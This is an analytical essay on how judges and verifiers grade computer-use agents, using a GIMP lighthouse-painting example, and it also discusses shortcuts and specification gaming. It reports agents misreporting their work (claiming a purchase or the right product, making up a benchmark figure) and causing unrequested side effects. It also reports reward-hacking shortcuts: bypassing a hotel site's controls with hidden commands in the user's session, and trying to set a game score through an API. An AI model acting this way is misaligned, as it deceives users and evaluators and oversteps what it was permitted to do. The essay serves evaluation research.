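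A record can also show that an agent spoiled a better earlier version. IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) describes a drawing test by the startup TryAI. Four models could choose a colour, set the pressure, draw strokes, smudge and erase. They copied the *Mona Lisa* and *The Starry Night* and made five drawings from written prompts. They could stop at any time to inspect the canvas and decide what to fix. TryAI measured how similar each copy's structure was to that of the original.

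All eight copies scored lower at the end of the run than at some earlier point. Gemini 3.6 Flash reviewed its *Mona Lisa* 22 times. Its score peaked around the fifth review, and the model made the drawing worse over the next 17. Claude Fable 5 reviewed its version 27 times, but the drawing barely improved after the fifth.

The result for all eight runs is less striking than it sounds, because most runs would end below their peak even if scores went up and down at random. Over 22 reviews, a random score would be highest at the last review only about 5% of the time. Gemini's long decline is better evidence that the model failed to judge when to stop. Structural similarity is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a change can make a copy less exact but nicer to look at.

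Still, other tests suggest the same thing. One example is the bird that Claude Opus 5 crowded with rain in PainterBench. *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, an informal test of models from 2025, let the models decide when to stop revising a drawing. Some made four passes and others six, and the author concluded that none of them could tell when to stop.

For the lighthouse task, a grader could save the canvas at regular intervals and ask judges to compare the final picture with earlier versions, without telling them which came last. The outcome score should still depend on the picture the agent delivered. The comparison would help distinguish an agent that painted a good lighthouse and then ruined it, which needs a better stopping rule, from one that never painted a good lighthouse and needs to improve its painting.

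### Does one expert's route become the answer key?

The main objection to milestones is that they can bring back the reference answer that open-ended tasks were supposed to avoid, as a hidden list of correct steps instead of a correct picture. If the expert in a recording paints the sky first and the tower second, an agent that paints the tower first may fail milestones taken from that recording.

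Some of CutVerse's questions are open to this objection. One is whether a video clip is shorter "after clicking and dragging its right edge", with a tooltip showing the new duration. An editor can also shorten a clip with a keyboard shortcut or by cutting off the end. The video would be the same, but a strict judge would have to answer "no" because the agent didn't drag the edge and no tooltip appeared. The question about the glow effect is fairer because it depends only on the slider's new value, however the agent set it.

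It is hard to tell how often this causes wrong verdicts. The 98.3% agreement with professionals would be reassuring if the professionals had judged freely whether each agent had done the job. If they answered the same questions as the model, they would have made the same mistakes. Hu and colleagues do not specify which of these the professionals did. A direct test would be to have a second expert do each task their own way, then grade the recording against the first expert's milestones. Any milestone that the second expert misses while still completing the task is probably too narrow.

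The objection matters little for many editing tasks because the brief specifies the operation. If the user asks for a cross dissolve with a certain setting, it is fair to check for exactly that. The objection matters more as the brief leaves more decisions to the agent.

OSWorld-Pro takes its subgoals from the goal rather than from an expert's route, but it excludes open-ended tasks. Annotators keep a task only if the goal fully specifies the intended outcome. They also drop tasks whose subgoals do not depend on one another, so each remaining task has a natural order. Zhilin Wang and colleagues chose this rule to avoid easy tasks made of unrelated parts. The order also makes progress easier to measure, because an agent at the seventh subgoal must have got past the first six.

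The order of the subgoals is also built into the judge's instructions. At each step, the judge may choose only the subgoal the agent was just working on or the next one. This would work badly for a painter who finishes the tower and then returns to the sky to adjust the light, because the judge would have no correct label for that step, even if it greatly improved the painting.

CanvasAgent's rubric is more flexible about order, which is "not mandatory" if another order achieves the same goal. But when the judge has a list of necessary tools, the agent is supposed to use all of them, so an agent that works well without one of them can lose points. The list is less restrictive than a fixed sequence, but it is still partly a reference answer.

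### Fair milestones for the lighthouse

The lighthouse brief would not qualify for OSWorld-Pro because it leaves most of the picture open and an agent can paint the sky and the tower in either order. Only the export has to come after the painting.

Fair milestones for it would describe what the canvas shows, without prescribing how it got there. These examples show the difference:

| Possible milestone | Good work that it would fail |
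|---|---|
| The agent drags the gradient tool across the canvas | A sky painted with a soft brush |
| The agent finishes the sky before starting the tower | A painting that begins with the tower |
| The project has a separate layer for the tower | A painting made on a single layer |
| The canvas shows a recognisable tower | A distant lighthouse that appears only as a light, if the judge is strict |
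| The exported PNG matches the final canvas | A picture deliberately resized during export, if the check is strict |

The last two are much fairer than the first three, but they still need some tolerance. A benchmark builder could look for such problems by asking several painters to make the picture in different ways, such as with brushes, geometric selections or a script inside GIMP. If a good painting fails a milestone, that milestone should be changed or removed, unless the brief explicitly requires it.

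The grader should also accept milestones in any order and allow the agent to undo its work. Painting a tower, deleting it and painting a better one is a normal way to work. The grader should judge the outcome by whether the final picture has a tower, and can separately record how many attempts it took.

Milestones this general are fair to agents that paint in different ways, but they are easy to meet. An agent that opens a generated picture of a lighthouse meets all the milestones about the canvas at once. In the record, the canvas would go from blank to finished in a single step, whereas a picture painted by hand would usually develop over many. A script that draws the whole scene inside GIMP could cause the same sudden change, so the grader would have to look at what the agent did in that step to tell where the picture came from.

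## How does a judge read a full record of an agent's actions?

A run with several hundred actions produces several hundred screenshots, and the one that decides the verdict may be anywhere among them. A model judge can easily overlook it when given all of them at once, and will miss everything that happened earlier if given only the last few.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two prominent compromises. The evaluator of WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, gives a vision-language model the agent's final answer and all the screenshots, or the last 30 if there are more. It leaves out the list of actions. WebJudge, the judge for the benchmark Online-Mind2Web, rates each screenshot's relevance to the task and keeps at most five. It reads all the actions but ignores the final answer, because the agent may have made it up.

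Suppose an agent paints a lighthouse in 200 strokes, exports the image after the 150th and doesn't export the later changes. WebVoyager's evaluator would see only the last 30 strokes, so it would miss the export. WebJudge might choose five screenshots of the tower because they look most relevant to the task.

### What simple judges missed

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of such judges. Experts labeled 1,302 web runs by four now-outdated models, recording whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether it got stuck in a loop. None of the 12 model judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs that each judge passed were failures.

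The benchmarks' own scripts had the opposite weakness. Their precision was 83.8%, but they recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. One script accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. Such errors changed the agents' ranking. On the benchmark WebArena, the scripts scored Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o (29.5% against 25.6%), while the experts scored GPT-4o higher (42.3% against 33.3%).

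The model judges often accepted what the agent wrote about its own work. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and a judge without screenshots accepted the claim. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge described it as purchased.

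Screenshots help catch these mistakes. When Qian and seven co-authors removed them from the 150 recorded failures in their audit, one model judge changed 12 of its verdicts and another changed 13. The number of successful runs that one judge found the benchmark had wrongly rejected fell from 14 to 8, and the other judge's count fell from 10 to 6.

It is less clear whether judges should also read the agent's comments. Cui and colleagues compared a judge that saw only screenshots with one that also received the agent's actions and comments. The extra text raised the judge's accuracy on a strong agent's runs from 83.7% to 84.7%, but lowered it on a weak agent's runs from 86.7% to 85.3%. They attribute the drop to false statements in the weak agent's reasoning.

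### How the Universal Verifier reads a run

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues released in April 2026, splits the reading into many small questions. Before seeing any of the run, a model uses the brief to write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. For the lighthouse, the rubric might give 4 points for a recognisable lighthouse painted in GIMP, 3 for a dusk scene and 3 for exporting it as a PNG.

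Early versions wrote the rubric and scored the agent against it in a single model call. The model tended to choose criteria that suited what the agent had already done. Separating the two steps removed this problem.

Models also tend to invent requirements. In one task, the agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric also included criteria for ticket information and web links, so the agent got 5 of 9 points and failed. Without the invented criteria, it got 5 of 6 and passed.

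The criteria also have to be independent, so that an agent does not lose points several times for one mistake. One agent had to find the boy-band member with the longest last name and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of the verifier's improvement during development.

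Next, a model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. A lighthouse run with 200 screenshots and three criteria needs 600 scores but only 200 model calls, because each call scores one screenshot on all the criteria. These calls can run at the same time. For each criterion, the verifier keeps only the few most relevant screenshots. This solves the problem in the earlier example, because the export criterion keeps its own screenshots even if most of the others show the tower more clearly.

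When several screenshots are equally relevant, the verifier prefers the later ones. This makes sense for judging the finished picture, but in a long painting run, nearly all the late screenshots show the tower, so the ones selected for the tower criterion may not show how it got there.

The verifier scores the run against the rubric twice, once from the agent's actions and comments and once with the selected screenshots. If the two scores disagree, it goes by the screenshots. This comparison can expose small details that the agent made up. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, although the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%.

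A separate step checks for unrequested side effects, since a rubric can't cover everything an agent might do. In one task, the user only wanted to compare shipping options for a car part, but the agent also added the part to the cart. Finally, a model decides whether the user's goal was reached, and another step classifies the errors.

All this takes far more computation than asking one question. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 model calls.

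### Process and outcome scores for the lighthouse

The Universal Verifier reports a process score from 0 to 1 and a separate outcome score of success or failure. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

process score = (sum of earned points) / (sum of maximum points)

Both sums include only the criteria that apply. If the user writes "export as PNG, or as JPEG if that fails", the JPEG criterion counts only if the PNG export fails.

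The outcome score indicates whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Under the verifier's guidelines, this user would forgive trivial faults, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but not an unrequested purchase.

Here is how the 10-point rubric could apply to four lighthouse runs:

| What happened | Points | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent painted and exported the picture | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | Success |
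| GIMP's export was broken, and the agent reported this | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | Failure |
| The agent forgot to export | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | Failure |
| The agent exported the picture but overwrote one of the user's photos | 10 of 12 | 0.83 | Failure |

In the second run, the agent did nothing wrong, but the user still has no PNG. In the fourth, the search for side effects adds a criterion worth 2 points, and the agent earns none of them. The size of that deduction is a matter of judgement. When Rosset and colleagues compare process scores with human verdicts, they count 0.8 or more as a success, so the fourth run would pass on process despite the lost photo.

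The two scores can differ a lot. When a GPT-5 agent attempted 597 tasks from WebTailBench, another web benchmark, the verifier passed 63.5% of the runs on process but only 39.9% on outcome. The outcome score is more useful to a user who needs the result, though a developer may care about the process score to learn whether the agent works sensibly.

Neither score is much evidence of whether the lighthouse is a good picture. The ban on invented criteria protects agents from arbitrary demands, but it also excludes composition, brushwork and everything else the brief leaves out. The outcome judge could still decide that a reasonable user would reject a dull picture, but that verdict would depend on the model's taste.

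### How well the verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a set of web runs with human labels for both process and outcome. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators working through the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The agent in every run was Fara-7B, a small model from 2025.

The table shows agreement on the outcome. It gives false positives as a share of failed runs and false negatives as a share of successful runs.

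| Judge and its model | Kappa, 140 runs | False positives | False negatives | Kappa, 106 runs | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
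| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed run, which is especially valuable in training, where a false positive rewards bad behaviour. A stronger model explains only part of this. When WebVoyager's evaluator used GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o, it passed far fewer failed runs but also rejected more successful ones.

The Universal Verifier still rejects almost a third of successful runs. Some of this strictness comes from the choice of model. In one test on the 140 runs, using the same rubrics, GPT-5.2 passed none of the failed runs and rejected 28% of the successful ones, while GPT-5.1 passed 12% of the failed runs and rejected 14% of the successful ones. GPT-5.1 agreed better with people, with a kappa of 0.74 against 0.68, even though it had more false positives.

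The kappa of 0.58 on the 106 runs overstates how well the verifier agrees with people. The annotators judged each run twice, first without the verifier's output and then after reading its verdict and reasons. The 0.58 compares the verifier with the second set of verdicts, which it had influenced. Against the first set, kappa is only 0.39, and the verifier rejects 62% of the runs that the annotators passed.

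The published rates fit the following counts. The annotators first passed 29 of the 106 runs, and the verifier passed 11 of those 29. After reading the verifier's reasons, the annotators passed only 17, so the verifier's verdict on one of these runs changes the false negative rate by about six percentage points.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The first set of verdicts doesn't support this, because the kappa between two annotators who had not seen the verifier's output was 0.57. The second set also gives the Universal Verifier an unfair advantage over WebVoyager and WebJudge, because the annotators never saw their reasons.

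After reading the verifier's reasons, annotators changed 16.6% of their individual outcome verdicts. Of the 34 changes, 31 went from success to failure. Some of these were clearly corrections. For example, one agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator was inclined to trust the agent because it had set all the filters correctly, but the verifier pointed out a cheaper car in the results. People may also accept a confident explanation when their own verdict was right. To measure this, researchers could show some annotators a plausible argument for the wrong verdict and count how many change their minds.

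The 140 runs avoid that problem, but Rosset and colleagues used them to improve the verifier, so its kappa of 0.64 is probably somewhat optimistic. Kappa on this set also varied by chance, ranging from 0.64 to 0.71 across tests with identical instructions.

Agreement on process was lower, with a kappa of 0.59 on the 140 runs and 0.43 on the 106. The annotators also agreed less with each other about process than about outcome. Whether the agent worked well is harder to judge than whether the user got what they wanted.

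All of this evidence comes from web tasks. Web pages are full of prices, dates and confirmation messages that a judge can read, while a painted canvas contains little text and changes only slightly with each stroke. The method should transfer fairly well to creative tasks with explicit requirements, such as the right file format, but it is much less certain to work as well for recognising a subtle change of light.

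### Disputed labels

Even expert labels can be disputed. Rosset and colleagues sampled 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the experts had labelled successful, and one of their annotators rejected 8 of them. In one rejected run, the user wanted the item whose image was a screenshot of a desktop computer, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot.

With only 30 runs, the true share of disputed labels could plausibly be from about 14% to 44%. The reviewer also applied the Universal Verifier's strict guidelines, so some of the 8 disputes may reflect a different standard rather than a mistake. Lù and colleagues found that a second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of one agent's runs, which suggests that people who share a standard can apply it fairly consistently.

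If the reviewer is right, some of the runs in AgentRewardBench that the scripts seemed to reject wrongly may have been failures, and the model judges' precision may have been even lower than reported.

The choice of standard matters even more for creative work. The verifier's human designer noticed during development that it failed many runs over minor issues, and added a general rule to separate "nitpicks" from critical failures. An AI research agent that tried to design a verifier from scratch reached about 70% of the human expert's quality in 5% of the time, but it mostly made small adjustments and missed such general rules. Most people would probably agree about what is a nitpick on a website, but they could see a slightly crooked tower in a painting as either a blemish or the painting's best feature.

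### Judges that open the workspace

A judge can see in the screenshots only what appeared on the screen. After the lighthouse agent exports its picture, the last screenshot may show only GIMP's canvas, so someone has to open the PNG to check whether it contains the whole picture.

In VAGEN, which Cui and colleagues presented in February 2026, a model first condenses the record, keeping what the agent saw and did but leaving out its plans. The judge reads this summary and looks at the final screenshot. If these aren't enough to reach a verdict, it can request earlier screenshots, and after that it can run commands or use the mouse and keyboard on the live machine.

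On OSWorld-Verified runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN's verdicts matched human verdicts 92.9% of the time. A judge that used the same model but only read the recorded run reached 84.7%. It saw only the last 15 screenshots, so some of the gap may come from missing the early part of the run. Still, VAGEN also beat ProRe (87.3%), an earlier judge that inspects the live machine but makes less use of the record.

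When Cui and colleagues stopped VAGEN from using the mouse and keyboard, its agreement with the benchmark's scripts fell from 83.1% to 79.4%. Stopping it from running commands and Python code lowered agreement only to 82.0%. This is encouraging for creative software, where a judge may have to open a panel or play a video to see what the agent did.

Cui and colleagues argue that many tasks are easier to check than to carry out. For example, an agent that buys a book has to find it, order it and pay, while the judge only has to look at the order page. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of tasks but judged 83.1% of runs correctly. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a judge that guesses would be right about half the time. The argument may also be weaker for creative tasks, since a painting has no equivalent of an order page, and judging whether its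 sky is convincing may take as much skill as painting it.

A judge that can act must also decide what to check and when to stop. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to make these decisions. The model writes a list of checks and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A second model, the Probe, then operates the computer to resolve the unresolved checks. In one task, the agent had to add notes to every slide of a presentation. The trained judge looked for a slide without notes, since one is enough to prove failure. GPT-5.4, without this training, asked for a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict.

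During training, the judge received the highest reward for a correct verdict without probing, and was penalized more for a wrong verdict if it had not probed. Its agreement with the OSWorld benchmark's scripts was 74.09% without probing and 82.00% with up to two rounds of probing. Most of the gain came from the first round.

The trained judge is a small model, but it did about as well on OSWorld as GPT-5.4, which reached 81.88%. It had a much clearer lead on phone tasks, scoring 77.50% against 66.25% for GPT-5.4 with worked examples. Across three benchmarks, it averaged 5.36 points higher than that version of GPT-5.4, while its Probe used roughly half as many tokens. These scores measure agreement with scripts rather than with people, so a judge that correctly accepted an unusual solution would lose points if the script rejected it.

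Training on better verdicts can also produce better agents. Training a small agent on VAGEN's verdicts raised its success rate on OSWorld-Verified from 22.4% to 34.3%, compared with about 30.5% for training on ProRe's. Wang and colleagues trained a different agent on VeriCUA's verdicts. The share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.93% to 47.14%, and on unfamiliar tasks involving several programs it rose from 17.57% to 22.97%.

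The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluator that combines an active judge with separate grades for process and outcome. In the report's main example, an agent must export a PDF that highlights overdue invoices. The record can show that the agent chose the export command, and a search of the folder can show that a PDF exists. But the evaluator has to open the file and compare it with the original workbook to find out whether the right invoices are highlighted.

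The evaluator reports task completion, process quality, efficiency, side effects and its own uncertainty separately. NorthCUA's developers use these grades to select training examples. They can exclude runs with many detours to get short demonstrations, or keep successful runs with useful corrections to teach an agent to recover from mistakes.

An active judge can also change the evidence. If it opens the lighthouse project and exports an image to look at, it may create the PNG that the agent failed to deliver. Wang and colleagues therefore tell the Probe not to complete or repair the agent's work. The NorthCUA evaluator captures the end state before inspecting it and keeps a separate log of its own actions. A grader of creative work should do the same, and preferably inspect a copy of the files.

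### Judging an interface by using it

Some products are hard to judge without using them. In *Computer-Use Agents as Judges for Generative User Interface*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) had one model write 52 small web applications for AUI-Gym and a computer-use agent try them out. Each application had 30 tasks. GPT-5 first checked which tasks the application supported, and the agent then attempted those. The model that wrote the application revised it using a summary of the missing functions and the agent's difficulties.

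When GPT-5 wrote the applications, this feedback raised the share of supported tasks from 67.9% to 81.5%, but the share that the agent completed rose only from 24.5% to 26.0% because the agent still had trouble using the applications. The feedback helped a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, more. Its supported tasks rose from 42.1% to 60.1%, and its completed tasks from 7.3% to 19.0%.

The score therefore depends on both the agent's skill and the application's quality. A button that the agent can't find lowers the design's score even if most people would see it immediately. Newer agents would probably complete many more of the tasks.

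Lin and colleagues found that the agent's feedback also led to stronger contrast, simpler layouts and less decoration, which suited their aim of designing interfaces for agents. But one of the briefs asked for a hand-drawn watercolour look, and its client might well prefer a version that was harder for the agent to use. An agent can test whether a creative product works, but its success rate is a poor measure of whether people would like the product.

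### Finding patterns in many records

People have to read many records to find out what usually goes wrong, because a developer can't learn this from a verdict on one run. It helps if software can direct readers to the important parts.

In the audit by Qian and co-authors, people reviewed 104 recorded failures, including every run on which the two model judges disagreed. On these deliberately difficult cases, kappa was 0.59 between the two human groups but 0.19 to 0.32 between a human group and a model. On all 150 runs, the models agreed fairly well about whether the benchmark's verdict was right (0.71) but much less about why an agent had failed (0.41).

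The reviewers found that 122 of the runs were genuine failures. In 29.5% of these, the main problem was that the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". Errors in carrying out a plausible plan, such as clicking the wrong button, accounted for only 13.9%.

A simple program could search for such loops without a model by looking for repeated actions that don't change the screen. Human readers could then spend their time on failures that are harder to interpret. In GIMP, this search might find an agent that makes stroke after stroke on a hidden layer. It could also raise false alarms, for example when an agent repeatedly checks a slow Blender render before the picture changes. Qian and co-authors propose the search but have not tested its accuracy, and they recommend comparing it with human labels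 before anyone relies on it.

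## When does a shortcut such as pasting a generated image count as failure?

A grader who has read the whole record may know that the agent took its lighthouse from an image generator and only exported it from GIMP. Whether the run failed still depends on what the brief and the rules allowed, and on what the test is for.

### Forbidden, unforeseen and professional routes

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of a task, or its scoring rule, without achieving what the task's author wanted. Reward hacking means much the same thing. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that do machine-learning research, applies the term "reward hacking" to a solution that scores well but "fails to track the intended objective". This definition covers ordinary optimisation towards the wrong target as well as deliberate exploitation, so an agent can reward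 hack without intending to deceive.

Both terms depend on what the task's author intended, which is often unclear from a short brief. It therefore helps to ask whether the rules forbid the shortcut, whether they allow it only because nobody thought of it, or whether professionals work that way.

A shortcut is easiest to judge when the task forbids it. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 114 tasks that combine graphical programs with the command line, forbids agents from fabricating screenshots, renders or measurements. An agent may openly skip something it can't produce, but a run that breaks the rule scores zero. Likewise, if the lighthouse brief requires the agent to "use only GIMP's own drawing tools", importing a picture is a failure, however good the picture is. GIMP can also run scripts that draw, and the brief's wording leaves unclear whether those are allowed.

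Some unforeseen shortcuts are failures, and others are acceptable. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes a task in which the user wants the shortest walking route, but the script checks only the places along the way. An agent could get full credit for a driving route, which is no use to someone on foot. In another of the benchmark's tasks, agents can succeed either by using the program's controls or by editing its saved state directly, and the user gets the same result.

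Methods that professionals use can look like shortcuts to someone who expects clicks and drags. One OSWorld 2.0 task asks the agent to cover every spider in a game video with black. The video editor Shotcut was already open, but the agent looked at sample frames and wrote a script for ffmpeg, a command-line video tool, instead. XLANG Lab calls this a well-reasoned strategy. The agent lost no points for using a script, and scored 0.69 because one black box missed its spider and others covered too much background.

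Many designers use stock photos, and some use image generators, so importing a picture can be normal professional practice. It may still be unacceptable in some tests, just as a school may ban calculators from an arithmetic exam even though accountants use them.

### What is the test for?

If the test measures the value of the finished work, a pasted generated image may pass, because a client who needs a picture for a leaflet may not care who or what made it. The grader should then judge it like any other picture, including whether it fits the brief and whether the client may legally use it. But the score will partly measure the image generator, so comparing agents is only fair if they all have access to one.

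If the test measures skill with GIMP, the run provides almost no evidence. It shows that the agent can open and export a file, but not whether it can use a brush, a mask or a gradient. XLANG Lab's label "untested" is useful here. When its researchers examined whether agents could handle particular difficulties, they marked each run as "handled", "blocked" or "untested", and they counted a run as "untested" if the agent used a shortcut to avoid the difficulty.

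Runs that use the shortcut still have to be scored for a leaderboard. Suppose an agent gets 100 painting briefs. It paints 40 pictures, 30 of them good, and pastes generated images for the other 60 briefs. Its success rate when it paints is 75%, but that probably overstates its skill if it pastes whenever a brief looks hard. Without the shortcut, it could have succeeded on anywhere from 30 to 90 of the briefs. Counting the pasted images as failures gives a score of 30%, the low end of that range. This is a reasonable rule for a skill test, as long as the developers report how many of the failures were shortcuts.

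If the test measures faithfulness to the user, the answer depends on what the user wanted:

| What the user wanted | Does the pasted lighthouse satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Any attractive picture of a lighthouse at dusk | Yes, if it is good enough |
| A hand-painted look | Perhaps, because a generator can imitate brushwork |
| A tower that they can move later | Not as a single flat image |
| An entry for a contest that bans generated images | No |

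The wording of the brief is some evidence of what the user wanted. In the online communities studied for GoldiBench, almost nobody who asked for a photo edit named a tool, so someone who writes "paint" and "in GIMP" probably has a reason for being that specific. Without other information, it seems sensible to assume that they want the agent to paint.

What the agent tells the user also matters. If it says, "I used a generated image; would you like me to paint one instead?", the user loses a little time. If it claims to have painted the picture, the user may submit the picture to the contest. A grader of faithfulness should treat the false claim as a serious fault even if the picture itself would have been acceptable.

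### The dispute over code and the interface

The pasted lighthouse is an extreme case of a more common shortcut, in which an agent writes code or sends commands where a person would click. Researchers disagree about whether agents should do this.

In *Programming with Pixels*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave agents 300 programming tasks of 15 kinds in a version of the code editor VS Code. The best agent averaged 22.9% when it could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard. When agents could also edit files directly and run shell commands, the best average was 50.7%. On one set of simple coding exercises, the score was 25% without this access and 100% with it. The agents could write the code, but had trouble typing it into the right place.

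These results are now mainly of historical interest because the best model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.0, from 2025. The gap was already shrinking, from 35.0 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 27.8 with Sonnet 4.0. The main experiments also stopped each run after 20 steps, which probably hurt the agents that had to click. Even with direct file access, agents returned to the screen when they needed to see something. In tasks that involved copying a web page's design, 87.5% of their actions used the graphical interface.

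Later comparisons are less one-sided. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared screen-based and command-line agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with the same goals, starting states and checks for both. The best screen-based agent completed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent 48.2%. The command-line agents used ready-made skills, and when the researchers extended these, the command-line figure rose to 69.3%. The benchmark's own checks guided the extension, so the improvement may be smaller on new tasks.

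Wei and colleagues also found that agents using the screen succeeded more often than the command-line agent on the 343 tasks that both could attempt. The command-line agent was faster, taking 141 seconds per task compared with 288 for GPT-5.4 and 622 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the screen. By contrast, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that every command-line agent beat every screen-based one on 45 phone tasks, but those tasks were chosen to favour the command line.

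*CLI-Anything* (2026) makes a more general argument for code. It argues that agents should normally work through commands that connect to the real software, with the graphical interface available to people and as a fallback, and that code can often build whatever code can check. This is convincing for a spreadsheet or a mechanical part but less so for a painting, since code can't check whether the sky looks right.

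In *GenClaw*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to pictures. They want agents to place objects, text and layers by writing code instead of imitating mouse actions. Code does poorly on hair, soft edges and natural textures, so their system then passes the sketch to an image generator, which adds colour, light and material. Generating an image is the last step of the intended method, but the agent still decides the composition, which it would not do if it requested a finished lighthouse. The system can also split an image into layers, so even a user who wants to move the tower might be satisfied.

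Software companies are making such routes official. Hale reported in *Adobe wants you to spend less time editing and more time creating* (2026) that Adobe opened its Creative Cloud apps to outside AI agents in November 2026. Calling an agent's use of a connection a workaround would be odd when the program's maker provides that connection for agents.

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that agents use code to avoid the interface because they are bad at operating it. Some work can only be done through the interface, and a program may behave unexpectedly when an agent bypasses its controls. The company also considers these workarounds wasteful, because finding a website's hidden commands is harder than clicking its button. Steelman Labs is developing its own model for operating interfaces, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.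 Its post includes a demonstration video of that model but no benchmark scores.

The argument still deserves attention, and other papers give further reasons to use the screen. *ClawGUI* (2026) points out that users can't watch command-line operations or step in. This matters more for a painting than for most office work, because the user may only discover what they want as the picture takes shape. However, *HybridCUA* (2026) notes that repeated edits on screen can take a long series of clicks where a short script would do, and each click is another chance for an error that spoils later steps.

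An agent that chooses freely between clicks and code is usually better for someone who wants the finished work. But Steelman Labs is right that a score earned with code is poor evidence that the agent can operate a program that only has a graphical interface. The harness, the software that fixes which tools the agent may use, largely determines whether a benchmark measures skill with the interface or the ability to produce the work by any means. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, gives its agents a shell on OSWorld 2.0, where the main official baselines typically use only graphical actions, so scores from the two set-ups are not comparable as measures of skill with the interface.

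Counting clicks doesn't reliably show which route an agent took. In WeaveBench, GPT-5.5 often took screenshots and moved the mouse through shell commands, even though it had dedicated tools for both. When Li and colleagues counted those commands as graphical actions, the graphical share of its work rose from 33.9% to 62.9%.

### Shortcuts in published runs

OSWorld's virtual machines include a terminal, and many of its tasks can be done with that alone. Epoch AI's estimate that an agent could do about 15% of them using only a command line now looks low. Li and colleagues tested an agent that never saw the screen, and it was as accurate as a screen-based agent using the same model while taking about half as many steps. Working this way isn't cheating, because the rules allow it, but it makes an OSWorld score weak evidence of skill with a mouse.

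Some runs on OSWorld 2.0 are more questionable. One task asks the agent to reach a passing score in a browser version of Chrome's dinosaur game. GPT-5.5 inserted a script into the page to read the game's pixels and generate the key presses. XLANG Lab marked this run "untested" because the task was meant to test whether an agent can react to a moving scene through screenshots.

Steelman Labs shows a step from a different run, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set its last score to 150 through the website's API. This shortcut is worse than GPT-5.5's script, which at least played the game, because a changed score would record a game that nobody played.

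In another task, a user wants the agent to open a hotel's booking page and select the Deluxe Suite, and will enter the personal details themselves. GPT-5.5 had trouble with a moving pop-up. It then read the website's code, found hidden commands and used one to open the checkout for the right room. It received full marks. XLANG Lab objects that the agent used the user's logged-in session to get around the site's controls. The agent also wrote the final page's address itself, including the price, so the user can't be sure that the price on the page is the hotel's.

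OSWorld 2.0 has six tasks with a continuously changing screen, including these two. GPT-5.5 passed three of the six but apparently passed two of those only because of the shortcuts, so its 50% score greatly overstates its ability to handle moving screens.

Steelman Labs lists further examples, including two agents that bought a train ticket by sending a request directly to the site, and GPT-5.5 using a Python script to combine two images in GIMP. XLANG Lab's paper confirms GPT-5.5's runs with the hotel and the dinosaur game but does not describe the others. The GIMP example is the least troubling, since people write scripts for GIMP too.

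The company's claim that agents bypassed the visible interface in "most tasks" is too strong. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 did so in 27 of 108 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 45, a third of all runs. Even these counts include force-quitting a program and changing system settings. GPT-5.5 used hidden programming interfaces to get around the controls in only 6 tasks, and Opus 4.7 in only 3. "Most" is accurate for GPT-5.5 if a bypass includes any work done mainly through code or files. GPT-5.5 worked mainly that way in 77 tasks, and Opus 4.7 in only 15.

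### Has an agent ever pasted in a generated picture?

There seems to be no published case of an agent pasting in a generated image when asked to paint in a program like GIMP. This is weak evidence that agents wouldn't do it, because few painting tests give them an image generator. AgentDrawBench's paint-program version, for example, doesn't let the agent import pictures.

The closest case is the bathroom project in the Remote Labor Index, where GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive generated picture alongside a misshapen 3D model. The picture fails even when judged as finished work, because the client needed to see the redesigned room and the picture was not based on the agent's model.

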